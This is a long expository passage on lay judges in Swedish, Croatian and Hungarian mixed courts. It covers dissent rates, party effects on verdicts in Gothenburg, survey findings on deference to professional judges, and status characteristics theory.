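Jokkala (2008), in *Man märker att folk tycker olika, men på papperet ser det ut*, describes the individual vote as part of a longer change in which nämndemän became fewer but gained formal power. In 1918, twelve sat at a trial. By 2008, there were three in the district courts and two in the courts of appeal, where they usually sat with three professional judges. Since 1975, each party's share of the nämndemän has had to match its share of seats on the council that appoints them. Parliament made this rule after a council with a Social Democratic majority appointed only Social Democrats.

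Official documents give several reasons for having nämndemän, including public trust and knowledge of life outside the courts. A government bill in the 1970s also stressed their ability to represent views common among citizens, especially when the court chooses between prison and a milder sentence. Jokkala did not find this argument in later documents. According to the courts administration's booklet for nämndemän, every member of the court has a right and a duty to state an opinion, but the booklet presents agreement as the normal result.

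### How often members dissent

The courts administration kept no statistics on dissents when Jokkala was writing. The most detailed figures come from the district court in Gothenburg, Sweden. For *Politics in the Courtroom* (2015), the economists Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson collected the records of 956 cases that the court closed between 2009 and 2012. All involved crimes against a person, such as assault, threats, robbery or rape. Some had several defendants, so there were 1,152 outcomes.

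| Dissents in Gothenburg, 2009 to 2012 | Share of outcomes |
|---|---|
| Any member dissented on the verdict or sentence | 8% |
| The professional judge dissented | About 3% |
| At least one nämndeman dissented | About 5% |
| A dissenter wanted a harsher result | 5% |
| A dissenter wanted a milder result | 3% |

Many of these dissents concerned only the sentence. Just 4% of cases had a dissent on the verdict.

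The panel has only one professional judge, so a dissent by that judge means the nämndemän have outvoted the judge. This happened for roughly 35 of the 1,152 defendants, which shows that nämndemän do not always do as the judge wishes.

The judge also seems to be outvoted about as often as any one nämndeman. Fewer than 2% of the nämndemän's votes on the verdict were dissents, while the judge's 3% includes dissents on the sentence. The comparison is rough and does not show that the two have equal influence. A nämndeman who gives way during the deliberation leaves no dissent to count, and professional judges may be more willing to put their disagreement in writing.

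The 5% for nämndemän is close to the German figure for Schöffen only by coincidence, because the two measure different things. The Swedish figure is the share of panels on which at least one of the three nämndemän openly disagreed and was outvoted. In Germany, individual Schöffen told Glöckner and Landsberg that they would have preferred a different decision in 4 to 5% of cases, whether or not they had said so openly.

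Dissent may also be more common in this sample than in Swedish criminal cases generally, because the researchers took all the cases with the gravest charges but only some of those about simple assault and threats, and left out most property crime. Jokkala cites an older count that found less disagreement. Two media students went through 9,370 criminal cases that the Stockholm district court decided in 1992, and 97% were unanimous. A student count from more than three decades ago can only suggest that the rate of dissent was low elsewhere too.

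### Agreement on paper

Jokkala held four group interviews and five individual interviews with nämndemän from district courts in and around Stockholm to learn how they describe their work. The nämndemän came from parties on different sides of politics.

Their accounts suggest that unanimous judgments often follow disagreement. One woman, whom Jokkala calls Ida, said that somebody always sees the case a little differently. She had objected several times, and the judgment had changed about twice. Otherwise, she said, people say "okay" in the end, and on paper it looks as if everyone agrees.

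Interviewees described the discussion as a kind of bargaining. One explained that if the judge proposes three months in prison and a nämndeman proposes six, the court settles on something in between. Others said they tried to find a way to fit their opinion into the law. Sometimes they waited for the judge to make the deciding proposal. They rarely pressed an objection to the point of being outvoted, and several thought it improper to record a dissent except in extreme cases. Jokkala calls the resulting agreement a feigned consensus.

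Many of these nämndemän stopped partway through the four steps from disagreement to outvoting. They said what they thought, but compromised or gave up before the vote.

Not everyone behaved this way. One man said he dissented at least every third time, and found it stranger for a judge and three nämndemän to agree on everything than to differ. Another recalled cases in which the nämndemän had departed from the statute book. The judge had told them they were right to do so, but that a judge had to follow the law and would dissent. A third interviewee questioned whether nämndemän should be expected to rely on what the judge tells them about the law, as most German guidance assumes they will.

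The interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and people who agree to talk about being a nämndeman may take more interest in the role than most who hold it. But the interviews do show how judges can disagree during deliberation and still deliver a unanimous judgment. The Gothenburg researchers later examined this on a larger scale.

The interviews were less informative about politics. Most interviewees insisted that party views play no part in court. They saw politics as the opposite of impartiality and associated political judging with extremists. One remembered two lay judges with extreme views who had argued, outside the courtroom, that their opinions should influence their decisions.

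### Panels drawn by lot

The way Gothenburg's court assigns nämndemän made it possible to test whether their political party matters. The court had almost 350 nämndemän in early 2013. Each tells the court which weekdays they can serve, and coordinators give them about 15 dates for the coming year. The coordinators put those who share a date into groups of three and send the first group to the first courtroom, the second to the second, and so on. The nämndemän do not know which case or judge they will have until they arrive.

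The coordinators try to mix men and women, ages and parties within a group, and they prefer experienced nämndemän for murder and rape cases, so assignment is not entirely random. But they do not match particular parties to particular defendants, which is what matters for the study. Anwar and colleagues checked this with 40 statistical tests of whether the make-up of the groups was related to features of the cases. Two were significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance alone.

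Most panels had at least one Social Democrat and at least one member of the centre-right Moderates, so the researchers concentrated on parties further from the centre. A nämndeman from the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party that opposes immigration, sat on the panel for 9% of the outcomes studied. The Left Party (Vänsterpartiet), which calls itself feminist, had one on the panel for 20%.

In surveys, Sweden Democrat voters want harsher punishment than Social Democrats do, and Left Party voters want milder punishment. One might therefore expect the first party's nämndemän to raise the conviction rate and the second party's to lower it. Neither happened across all cases. The differences appeared only when the researchers looked at who the defendant or victim was:

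- When the defendant had an Arabic name, having a Sweden Democrat on the panel raised the share of charges that ended in conviction by 17 percentage points. There was no significant effect for other defendants.
- When at least one victim was female, having a Left Party member on the panel raised it by 14 points. There was no significant effect when the victims were male.
- When the defendant was under 21, having a Sweden Democrat on the panel raised it by 16 points.

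The comparisons account for differences between judges and leave out defendants who fully admitted guilt. The first two results fit the parties' positions. The third is harder to explain because the Sweden Democrats had no particular policy on young defendants in court.

Sweden Democrats judged only 94 of the defendants in the main analysis. If about 22% of those had Arabic names, as in the sample as a whole, the 17-point estimate is based on some 20 people and corresponds to three or four of them. The result is statistically significant, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The Left Party result is more reliable because it is based on roughly 100 defendants.

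Researchers who try enough combinations of parties and cases will find some striking differences by chance. In a later draft of *Politics in the Courtroom*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson say that these were the only three features of cases they tested this way. They also repeated the analysis using only panels with one Social Democrat, one member of a centre-right party and a third member whose party varied. The results were similar, though less precise.

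The study cannot show which panels were right. Sweden Democrat nämndemän may have convicted people with Arabic names on weak evidence, or the others may have acquitted too readily. Either way, the verdict on the same evidence should not depend on which nämndemän were on the rota that day.

### How one vote decides a case

Because a conviction takes three of the four votes, a single nämndeman decides the verdict in only one situation:

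| Votes to convict among the other three members | If the fourth member votes to convict | If the fourth member votes to acquit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Convicted | Convicted |
| 2 | Convicted | Acquitted |
| 1 | Acquitted | Acquitted |
| 0 | Acquitted | Acquitted |

If Sweden Democrats raised the conviction rate by 17 percentage points only through their own votes, the other three members must have split two to one for conviction on at least 17% of the charges against defendants with Arabic names. Only 4% of all Gothenburg cases had a recorded dissent on the verdict. The other members may have been divided unusually often in these cases, some who lost the vote may not have recorded a dissent, or the Sweden Democrats may have persuaded other members.

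Anwar and colleagues tested whether nämndemän influenced each other by comparing how each one voted when a Left Party member was on the panel and when the other members were more centrist. In cases with a female victim, a Left Party colleague raised the share of charges on which a nämndeman voted to convict by 13 percentage points. Sweden Democrats had a similar effect on their colleagues when the defendant had an Arabic name. The least experienced nämndemän changed their votes the most.

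This could be persuasion, which the researchers call a sway effect, or it could be dissent aversion. For example, a Left Party member, another nämndeman and the judge might all want to convict. The third nämndeman would prefer to acquit but, already outvoted, votes to convict so that the decision is unanimous. The record then shows a nämndeman voting with a Left Party colleague, although nobody has changed their mind and the verdict would have been the same.

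Nämndemän have reasons to avoid a pointless dissent. The judge has to write a summary of it, and they may all sit together again.

### Separating persuasion from dissent aversion

In the 2015 paper, Anwar and colleagues tried to separate the two by simulating a court in which nämndemän do not influence each other.

The researchers first estimated how likely each nämndeman was to vote for conviction, given that person's party and other characteristics and the facts of the case. They then removed the estimated influence of the other nämndemän on the panel, and a computer drew a vote for each of the three. Strong or weak evidence tends to push everyone in the same direction, so the program gave all three a shared random push towards or away from conviction. It then added the professional judge's actual vote and checked whether there were three votes to convict. The researchers ran this simulation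 500 times.

If a party's effect on verdicts is as large in the simulated court as in the real one, its nämndemän are changing verdicts through their own votes. If the effect is smaller in the simulation, some of the real effect comes from its nämndemän persuading others.

| | Real effect on convictions | Effect without influence between nämndemän | Share due to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party member, female victim | 14.2 points | 11.6 points | About 18% |
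| Sweden Democrat, defendant with an Arabic name | 23.0 points | 21.7 points | Under 6% |

The second row starts from 23 points instead of 17 because the simulation measured whether a defendant was convicted of anything, rather than the share of charges. It also used a slightly smaller sample. With so few defendants, a gap of 1.3 points is no evidence that Sweden Democrats persuaded anyone.

About 20% of the simulated court's cases had at least one dissent on the verdict, compared with 4% of the real ones. If the simulation is roughly right, about four in five of the splits that would occur if nämndemän did not influence each other disappear before the court issues its judgment.

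The researchers then asked whether dissent aversion alone could explain why nämndemän voted like their Left Party or Sweden Democrat colleagues. They switched the dissenting votes in 80% of the simulated cases with a split vote, to make the simulated court as unanimous as the real one. Since this simulation included no persuasion, if the influence on colleagues' votes was larger in the real data, the difference would have to come from persuasion.

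At least a third of the Left Party's influence on colleagues' votes remained, but almost none of the Sweden Democrats' did. These estimates are cautious because the method attributes every missing dissent to dissent aversion, although some of the missing dissenters had presumably been persuaded.

The third and the 18% in the table measure different things. Persuasion accounts for at least a third of the Left Party's effect on how colleagues voted, but only about 18% of its effect on verdicts, because most of that effect came from Left Party members' own votes. The University of Gothenburg's *Lay judges' political affiliations affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases* likewise attributes most of both parties' effect on verdicts to their members' own votes.

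The first step is the weak point. The researchers had to use the votes of nämndemän who had just deliberated together to simulate nämndemän who had not influenced each other. They could correct for colleagues' influence only as far as their statistical model captured it.

### What changed in later versions

In a later draft, Anwar and colleagues dropped the simulation and used a different method to separate persuasion from the wish to agree. The estimates of 17 and 14 points did not change.

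The new method tests whether the parties of the other two nämndemän still affect a nämndeman's vote after accounting for how those two voted. If both colleagues vote to convict, and the nämndeman is more likely to convict when one of them belongs to the Left Party, a wish for unanimity cannot be the whole explanation, because the colleagues' votes are the same in either case. The method overestimates the wish to agree, because strong evidence also makes people vote alike, so the remaining effect of party is a minimum estimate.

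By this measure, at least 15 to 30% of the main effects on colleagues came from something other than a wish for unanimity. For the Left Party in cases with a female victim, the share was at least 16%, about half the earlier minimum of a third.

The later draft also reports that nämndemän were more likely to convict a defendant with an Arabic name if a Left Party member was on the panel. Persuasion cannot easily explain this, because the Left Party is strongly anti-racist. The researchers suggest that its members may have provoked colleagues into defending their own position more firmly, which would mean that a lay judge can make colleagues less likely to agree by speaking up.

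The abstract of the published article (2019) repeats the main findings without figures. According to the abstract, at least some nämndemän genuinely changed their opinions, and this affected the outcome of trials. The effect of party on verdicts thus appears in successive versions of the paper, but the estimates of how much persuasion contributed depend heavily on the method.

### Do nämndemän still defer to the judge?

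In Gothenburg, the outcome of a case depended partly on which nämndemän sat on it, even after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. This would not happen if nämndemän always adopted the judge's view, so the strongest version of the deference thesis, that lay judges have no influence on the court's decisions, is wrong for this court.

Nämndemän could still follow the judge in nearly all cases without contradicting the study, because its two best-known effects are large but arise in few cases. A Left Party member helped decide about 20% of the outcomes, and half of all cases had a female victim, so both were true for roughly one defendant in ten. A Sweden Democrat judged a defendant with an Arabic name in about one in fifty. Multiplying these shares by the sizes of the effects, 14 and 17 percentage points, gives a changed result for fewer than 2 defendants in 100.

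They could also have much more influence than this, since comparing panels misses any influence that nämndemän of all parties share.

The researchers also did not measure how far the judge influences the nämndemän. Their simulation used the judge's real vote and removed only the influence that nämndemän had on each other. But they found that inexperienced nämndemän are the most easily influenced by their colleagues, and the same is plausibly true of the judge's influence.

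The study also confirms that dissent rates are a poor measure of deference. Nämndemän disagreed with the verdict in only a few cases out of a hundred, but it still mattered who they were.

The clearest evidence that nämndemän think for themselves is that some of them treat defendants differently according to their names. This gives mixed support to people who defend lay judges as a source of independent judgement.

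### Asylum appeals and the neighbouring countries

Party also seems to matter outside the criminal courts. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2015 working paper by Linna Martén on asylum appeals, which Swedish administrative courts hear. The courts were more likely to reject an appeal when a Sweden Democrat was on the panel. Unlike a criminal verdict, an asylum decision depends on whether a person needs protection, which the court often has to judge from that person's own account. Because the same party made a difference in both settings, the Gothenburg result is less likely to be a fluke of one court.

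The Gothenburg percentages cannot be applied directly to the mixed courts of Denmark, Norway and Finland. Ordinary criminal panels there have one professional judge and two lay judges, so a single lay judge decides the verdict whenever the other two members disagree. Swedish panels have four members and a tied vote means acquittal, so when three members split two to one, the fourth decides the verdict only if two of them want to convict. In Danish jury trials, where jurors and judges vote separately, one determined juror is far less likely to change the result.

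In Sweden, political parties nominate lay judges, which gives researchers a record of each one's politics, and Gothenburg's rota assigns them to cases almost at random. The study would be hard to repeat in a country that lacked either of these, even if it published its dissents openly.

### The 2026 audit

In October 2026 the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) published a review of the conduct and training of nämndemän (lay judges). Almost a third of the courts said that nämndemän's behaviour had damaged the court's credibility, according to the news agency report *Domstolar* (Skogelin, 2026). The auditor general, Christina Gellerbrant Hagberg, warned that such problems, and the fact that nämndemän do not fully reflect the population, could reduce trust in the justice system over time. *Nämndenmännens utbildning otillräcklig* ("Lay judges' training inadequate"; Gräsberg, 2026)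 quotes her warning.

The imbalance is an old one. In 2010, 46% of nämndemän were over 65 and only 16% were under 45.

The nämndemän's national association had long asked for more training and welcomed the review. Its chair, Linda Ingvarsson, told Gräsberg (2026), in *Riksförbundet*, that no other job starts with an introduction of one or two hours.

The figure of almost a third is a share of courts, not of nämndemän, and one person's bad behaviour may be enough for a court to report a problem. It also reflects the courts' own opinion of the damage, not a measured loss of public trust.

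The complaint about training is more relevant to deference. A nämndeman who has had an hour or two of introduction must learn most of the law from the professional judge on the case, and has little basis for questioning what that judge says about it. More training could make nämndemän more independent, but they may also learn to see cases as professional judges do if the courts' own judges train them.

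## What did the studies in Croatia and Hungary find?

Researchers in Croatia and Hungary asked both lay and professional judges how much the lay members of mixed courts contribute. In Hungary, 25% of lay judges but only 2% of professional judges said lay opinions carry serious weight in nearly every decision. Still, most in both groups thought the professional judge has more say than the lay judges.

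### The Croatian survey

In 1993, the criminologist Sanja Kutnjak Ivković gave questionnaires to 56 professional judges, 175 lay judges, 40 prosecutors and 102 private attorneys in two regions of Croatia. Ivkovic (1997) reports in *Lay Participation in Decision Making* that lay judges rarely disagreed with the professional judge and rarely used their power to outvote that judge.

Lay judges seldom asked questions at the trial, partly because they only sometimes got the chance. Professional judges, state attorneys and private attorneys thought the questions were not very important. Deliberation usually began with the professional judge summing up the evidence. Professional judges described the lay judges' comments during deliberation as few and minor.

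The attorneys could watch the trial but not the deliberation, so they knew only the questions first-hand. Their agreement with the professional judges on this point carries some weight, because prosecutors and defence lawyers want different things from a trial. But all three groups are lawyers, and may judge a question by its legal relevance. A question about whether the defendant still lives with his parents may look pointless to them, but it may help a lay judge decide between prison and a milder sentence.

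Only the panel members could describe the deliberation. As in the German surveys, professional judges may have understated the lay judges' part in it, and lay judges may have overstated it. The finding that open disagreements and lost votes were rare is more reliable than the finding that lay judges' comments were unimportant, because a disagreement or a lost vote is easier to remember than a passing comment.

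The lawyers had a low opinion of these contributions, but they and all the other groups had a positive view of mixed courts overall, most often a "somewhat favourable" one. Lay judges considered the system's political function its most important advantage, and a person can value that function without expecting lay judges to change many verdicts. A common criticism was that lay people could not understand and apply the law.

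Respondents thought that lay judges from big cities disagreed with the professional judge more than those from small towns did. This may be because lay and professional judges differ less in education and occupation in cities, and Kutnjak Ivković recommended reducing such gaps to encourage lay judges to speak up. But lay judges in small towns may be more likely to know the judge personally, or their courts may hear fewer doubtful cases. Respondents' impressions of how often lay judges disagreed cannot separate these explanations.

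Ivkovic considered the results consistent with status characteristics theory, which explains people's influence in a group by their differences in education, rank and skill. The results are also consistent with lay and professional judges seeing most cases the same way.

The survey also took place only three years after Croatia's first multi-party elections. The country's mixed courts dated from 1944, and many respondents had probably learned how to behave in them under one-party rule. The results may therefore reflect habits from that period as much as effects common to all mixed courts.

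### A survey cut short in Hungary

Hungary offers a rough test of whether lay judges become more independent when one-party rule ends, because researchers surveyed them both before and after.

Hungary's communist government introduced lay judges in 1949, officially to bring the people's sense of justice into the courts. In practice they mainly kept watch over judges trained under the old regime, according to Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi (2017), in *Laikus és professzionális bírák viszonya a kevert bíróságban* ("The relationship between lay and professional judges in the mixed court"). By the 1960s, the government had replaced most of those judges with loyal ones and no longer needed lay judges to keep watch. In the late 1960s, the sociologist Kálmán Kulcsár surveyed 1,223 lay judges and found that they seldom contributed to the judgment. One reason was that the authorities tended to choose older,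 retired people who would not get in the judge's way.

Badó and colleagues expected to find more active lay judges in a democracy, even though the rules had hardly changed. The usual panel still had one professional and two lay judges with equal rights.

The research team had hoped to survey all of the roughly 5,000 active lay judges, according to a companion paper, *Hungarian mixed court without representativity*. In 2015 and 2016 they distributed paper questionnaires at the courts, until the head of the national judicial office stopped them, saying that the office's management had not known what the questions were. The office later allowed an online version, but few lay judges filled it in. The team received answers from 348 lay judges and, through a separate online survey, 109 professional judges.

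The sample was not random. Almost three-quarters of the lay judges were 60 or older, about 70% were women, and more than a fifth came from a single county, Békés. The researchers considered throwing the data away, but decided to publish because the government was already planning to cut back the use of lay judges and there might not be another chance to study the old system.

### What lay and professional judges said

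The team asked both groups how professional judges prepare lay judges for a case, whether they let them ask questions and give opinions, and how much those opinions count.

| Hungary, 2015 to 2016 | Lay judges | Professional judges |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives lay judges the case papers | 28% | 11% |
| The judge usually or always lets them ask questions at the trial | 64% | 82% |
| The judge usually or always asks their opinion of the case | 84% | 80% |
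| Their opinions nearly always carry serious weight | 25% | 2% |
| Their opinions count, but the judge's professional authority dominates | 59% | 27% |
| Their opinions count little, not at all or only sometimes | 16% | 71% |

The two groups largely agreed about how often judges ask for lay judges' opinions, but not about what happens to the opinions afterwards.

Badó and colleagues think the professional judges' account of lay judges' influence is the accurate one. Lay judges who say a judge gives them no chance to ask questions are criticising the judge, but if they say their opinions do not count, they are also belittling themselves. This may be why they give a more positive answer about their influence.

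But professional judges had reasons to understate lay influence. They are responsible for the judgment and may like to think of it as their own professional work. Many Hungarian lawyers also wanted fewer lay judges, and in 2015 the justice ministry had already proposed limiting their role. A professional judge who shared this view had little reason to describe lay judges as influential.

The researchers also did not match lay judges with the professionals they had sat with, so some of the gap could come from differences between courts. In Békés, 44% of lay judges said their opinions carried serious weight, compared with 12% in Budapest and the surrounding county of Pest. Without Békés, the figure for lay judges is still about 19%, far above the professional judges' 2%, so the uneven sample explains only a small part of the gap.

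The professional judges' answers are more surprising because the two lay judges on the usual panel can outvote the professional judge. If lay opinions usually have little influence, at least one lay judge must usually agree with the professional judge or defer to them.

### Asking for an opinion and then ignoring it

The researchers sorted professional judges into types using a statistical method that groups similar answers. They applied it once to the lay judges' descriptions of the professional judges they had worked with, and once to the professional judges' descriptions of themselves.

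| Type of judge | As lay judges described them | As professional judges described themselves |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair": involves lay judges and takes account of their opinions | 47% | 28% |
| "Fair aristocrat": gives them the same opportunities but decides largely without regard to their opinions | 20% | 56% |
| "Distancing aristocrat": discourages questions, does not always ask for opinions and gives them little weight | 15% | 16% |
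| "Ambivalent": discourages questions but asks for opinions and gives them some weight | 19% | No such group |

More than half of the 93 professional judges fell into a group that let lay judges take part fully but gave their opinions almost no weight. That is a small sample, and the exact shares depend on how many groups the researchers chose to form.

In their model, Badó and colleagues first treated a request for the lay judges' opinions as part of making the decision. After seeing the professional judges' answers, they reclassified it as a matter of procedure, like letting lay judges question a witness. They concluded that most professional judges met the formal expectation by asking for lay judges' opinions, but rarely or never took those opinions into account.

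A lay judge might not be able to tell whether his or her opinion affected the decision. The professional judge might ask for an opinion in every case, listen politely and announce a decision that the lay judge can accept. If the two see most cases alike, the judgment will usually match the lay judge's view. The lay judge may then reasonably conclude that this view counted, even if the professional judge had already decided.

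The chance to take part also varied by region. In Békés county, 83% of lay judges said that professional judges usually or always let them ask questions, compared with 32% in Csongrád county. The researchers suspect that judges who work together pick up similar habits.

Lay judges in their third or later term were more likely than average to get the chance to ask questions, and 35% of them thought their opinions carried serious weight. Professional judges may trust lay judges they know, but lay judges who felt useless may also have left earlier. Only 1 of the 18 lay judges under 50 thought their opinions carried serious weight. University graduates were less positive about their influence than lay judges without a degree, which makes it unlikely that education alone brings influence. Graduates may expect more say and be more likely to notice when they do not get it.

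In Croatia, respondents thought city lay judges disagreed more, but in Hungary, lay judges in the capital felt less influential. Only 6 of the 60 who lived in Budapest thought their opinions carried serious weight, compared with 7 of the 17 who lived outside towns and cities. Both findings could be right, since people who disagree more often have more chances to see the judge overrule or ignore them. But the village group is very small, and Budapest's judges may give lay judges less opportunity to contribute.

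### Who disagreed, and who said so

The Hungarian team also asked how often lay judges had held a different opinion from the judge. The answers were:

- never: 42%
- once: 21%
- a few times or more: 37%

These figures, like the German 70%, are shares of people, not of cases. If lay judges disagreed in 4 to 5% of cases, as Glöckner and Landsberg's German Schöffen reported, about 42% would hear 20 cases without disagreeing. Many of the Hungarians had probably heard more than 20, since about a third were in at least their third four-year term. So they probably disagreed less often than the Germans, unless they had forgotten some cases or changed their minds before they had fully formed a view.

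The disagreements were also unevenly spread among the lay judges. If everyone had heard the same number of cases and been equally likely to disagree in each, and 42% had never disagreed, then about 37% would have disagreed once and 21% more often. The survey found almost the reverse, as more had disagreed repeatedly than once. Some lay judges had heard more cases than others, but some were probably also much more willing to disagree, or sat with judges who made it easier.

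Of the lay judges who had ever disagreed with the professional judge, 52% said they always told the judge, 38% said they sometimes did, and about a tenth mostly kept quiet. In all, 151 of 312 lay judges had either never disagreed or never said so. Only 10 of 297 had ever recorded a written dissent, and 5 of those had done so just once.

Badó and colleagues acknowledge that the 42% who never disagreed may have been deferring to the judge or may have found the judge's arguments convincing. The silence of those who did disagree is clearer evidence of deference, although some may have thought the point too small to mention.

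### Were lay judges more independent after one-party rule?

By these measures, lay judges had become somewhat more independent since Kulcsár's survey. In the 1960s, 54% had never held a different view from the professional judge's, and about three-quarters, including that 54%, had never voiced one. By 2015 and 2016, the share who had never voiced a different view had fallen to about half.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kulcsár had a larger and more carefully drawn sample. People in a one-party state may also have been reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they had opposed a judge, so some of the change could be in what people were willing to report. The researchers lacked the figures to make the same comparison for lay judges' influence on decisions.

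The researchers nevertheless conclude that lay judges are not passive and contribute more than many lawyers believe, although the professional judge still dominates. The evidence for dominance is stronger, because professional judges reported it directly and most lay judges agreed, while the conclusion about lay judges' contribution relies heavily on how they rated themselves. According to Harkai (2021), in *Excerpts from the Empirical Research in Hungary about Lay and Professional Judge*, the team interviewed ten lay judges and five professional judges at the end of 2016 to fill gaps left by the questionnaires. That group was too small to establish how commonly lay judges contributed or professional judges dominated.

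Polish research from the 1970s, which Badó and colleagues cite, found a similar gap. Lay judges rated their own role highly, while professional judges and attorneys considered it minor.

### Fewer lay judges since

Hungary's reform of criminal procedure, planned for 2018, kept lay judges only in military and juvenile criminal cases. The government argued that the 1949 system had been designed to suppress independent courts and could not continue unchanged under the rule of law. Badó and colleagues found the case for such a large cut unconvincing, since many democracies have similar courts. The remaining lay judges serve because of their knowledge of military life, teaching or psychology rather than their general life experience. The survey therefore mostly describes a kind of criminal court that Hungary has since given up.

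Poland has reduced lay participation further in practice. Machura and colleagues report that lay judges now take part in less than 0.6% of its criminal proceedings, after cuts that began in the 1990s.

Croatia still has mixed criminal courts, but its civil courts have no lay judges. A criminal case can go before a single judge or a panel, which may include lay judges, according to *Who's who in the proceedings*, a guide on the Croatian justice ministry's website.

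## Why do lay members give way?

Most of the lay judges in the Hungarian survey thought that the professional judge's authority dominated, although the two lay judges on the usual panel could outvote the judge. Lay members may give way because of the judge's standing, since people working on a shared task tend to follow the member with the most prestige, sometimes on questions where prestige is a poor guide. They may also do so for practical reasons, because the presiding judge has read the file, runs the hearing and the deliberation, knows how similar cases ended and can usually predict what a court of appeal would do.

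### Status in small groups

Researchers who study mixed courts often explain the effect of standing with status characteristics theory, which American sociologists developed in the 1960s. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1965), in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States*, started from earlier findings that people with higher standing in society or in an organisation had more influence in small groups, even when their standing had no obvious connection with the group's task. In jury studies, jurors' sex and occupation were related to whether they became foreman, started discussions and had influence. In three-man Air Force crews, rank affected the discussion in four tasks, some of which had little to do with being an officer.

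The proposed explanation is that people who want to get the answer right need to know whose opinion to trust. If they have never worked together, they have to guess from whatever they know about each other. An enlisted man knows that his partner is an officer, believes that officers are generally more able, and concludes that the officer is probably better at this task too.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of status characteristic. A specific characteristic is a particular skill, such as playing chess or knowing criminal law. A diffuse characteristic, such as occupation or education, also leads people to expect that someone will be good at most things. A professional judge usually has both kinds of advantage over a lay judge, through knowledge of the law and the prestige of the office.

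The theory applies to groups whose members want a correct answer and feel obliged to consider each other's opinions. Walker, Webster and Bianchi (2011), in *Testing the spread of status value theory*, give juries as an example. Mixed courts also fit, especially in Germany, where panels talk until everyone seems to agree. But the theory was developed for groups without an official leader, so the presiding judge's formal powers are an additional source of influence that it does not explain.

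### How rank becomes influence

*Ears of the Deaf* (Ivković, 2015) applies the theory to mixed courts through four hypotheses, called salience, burden of proof, aggregation and translation. They describe how differences in standing lead to differences in influence.

A characteristic is salient, meaning that people notice it, if it distinguishes the members of the group or if they already think it relevant to the task. On a panel of one judge and two retired teachers, all three have degrees, so profession rather than education sets the judge apart.

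The theory assumes that members treat a characteristic as relevant to the task unless they know it isn't, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks it is irrelevant. Members will therefore presume that a judge is better than a bus driver at telling whether a witness is lying, unless someone shows otherwise. This is how the theory explains deference on questions where legal training may be no help.

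*Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations* (2002) argues that the burden of proof assumption in status characteristics theory is inconsistent with the theory's own idea of a general expectation, and proposes a new version that makes different predictions in many situations.

Aggregation means that people combine everything they have noticed about a member into one overall expectation. An advantage counts for less if the person already has others. Finally, translation means that these expectations affect behaviour, so the member the group expects most from tends to speak more and to win disagreements.

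### Putting numbers on it

Walker, Webster and Bianchi tested a version of the theory on 101 women aged 18 to 20, using an invented status difference. Each woman said which of several paintings she preferred. The researchers then told her that she was an "S2" and her partner a "Q2", or the other way round. They told some participants that S2s had done well in an earlier problem-solving exercise, and others that S2s tended to have better jobs, more education and higher salaries.

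Each woman then looked at 25 slides, each showing two black-and-white patterns, and chose the one she thought had more white. She saw what was supposedly her partner's choice, then made a final choice that the partner would not see. The researchers faked a disagreement on 23 of the slides. Women with the better label kept their own answer about 71% of the time, and women with the worse label about 56%.

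The women deferred to a label that they had first heard of that day and that had no known connection with judging patterns. Their partner gave no reasons, so they could not have been persuaded by an argument. Their final choice was private, so they were not giving way to avoid a quarrel.

The theory's mathematical version predicts how often someone will keep their own view in a disagreement. The first step is to count the links between the person and success at the task. A diffuse characteristic such as occupation gives four links: the person is a judge, judges are generally able, an able person will be good at this task, and someone good at the task will succeed. A second route has five links and runs through the contrast with people who lack the characteristic, whom the group expects to fail.

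Longer routes have less effect. Henry Walker (1999), in *A Program for Calculating P(S) in Complex, Asymmetric Status Structures*, gives a standard function for the strength of a route with i links:

f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2 − i))

This gives 0.136 for four links and 0.054 for five. Two routes that favour the same person combine as follows:

f(i and j) = f(i) + f(j) − f(i) × f(j)

The judge's occupation therefore produces an expectation of 0.136 + 0.054 − 0.007 = 0.183. The lay judge has the opposite state of the same characteristic, so the lay judge's expectation is −0.183. The two expectations differ by about 0.365.

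The last formula converts this difference into the chance that a person keeps their own view when the other disagrees:

P = m + q × (own expectation − other person's expectation)

Here m is the chance of keeping one's view when an equal disagrees, and q measures how strongly expectations affect behaviour. In the experiment with the invented labels, the best estimates were m = 0.63 and q = 0.20. With these values, the professional judge would keep their view 70% of the time (0.63 + 0.20 × 0.365) and the lay judge 56% of the time (0.63 − 0.20 × 0.365).

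The values of m and q depend heavily on the experiment. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) lists the results of 28 studies, in which m ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 and q from 0.005 to 0.22. Only one study had a q above 0.20, and the median was about 0.095. The table therefore uses both values of q and sets m at 0.63, close to its median.

| How the judge differs from the lay judge | Expectation of each | Judge / lay judge holds out, q = 0.20 | Judge / lay judge holds out, q = 0.095 |
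|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0 | 63% / 63% | 63% / 63% |
| Occupation | ±0.18 | 70% / 56% | 66% / 60% |
| Occupation and education | ±0.33 | 76% / 50% | 69% / 57% |
| Occupation, education and a skill the question requires | ±0.83 | 96% / 30% | 79% / 47% |

Education adds less than occupation did because of how advantages combine. The required skill adds much more because its routes to success are shorter, at only two and three links. Legal knowledge is such a skill when the panel must decide what a statute means. On a question of fact, such as whether a witness is telling the truth, the judge may have only the general advantages in the third row.

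In a German court of three, both lay judges have to hold out to outvote the professional, so the professional can often prevail even if each lay judge gives way only half the time. If each held out independently, both would do so in about 25 to 32% of the cases in which both had disagreed with the professional at first, based on the third row, or 9 to 22%, based on the last row. The real chance is probably higher because they can encourage each other.

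These numbers illustrate the theory and are not estimates for real courts. In most of these experiments, strangers answered trivial questions without discussing them, while lay judges hear reasons and may send someone to prison. Compared with the basic experiment, q was higher when participants introduced themselves by closed-circuit television and lower in a computerised version. It is hard to guess what q would be when three people sit around a table.

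The experiment with the invented labels does show that a label can create deference, but the close fit between prediction and result is weak evidence for the exact formula. The theory predicted only two different rates of holding out across the four groups of participants, and the researchers had estimated two values, m and q, from the same data.

The main difficulty in explaining why lay judges defer is that the professional judge has more knowledge as well as more prestige. Even a lay judge who cared nothing for rank would have good reason to listen to the person who had read the file. The Croatian results fit status characteristics theory, but they would also fit a panel that sensibly followed its best-informed member. A better test would look at which lay judges persuade the panel when they disagree with the professional judge.

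### What helped an objection succeed

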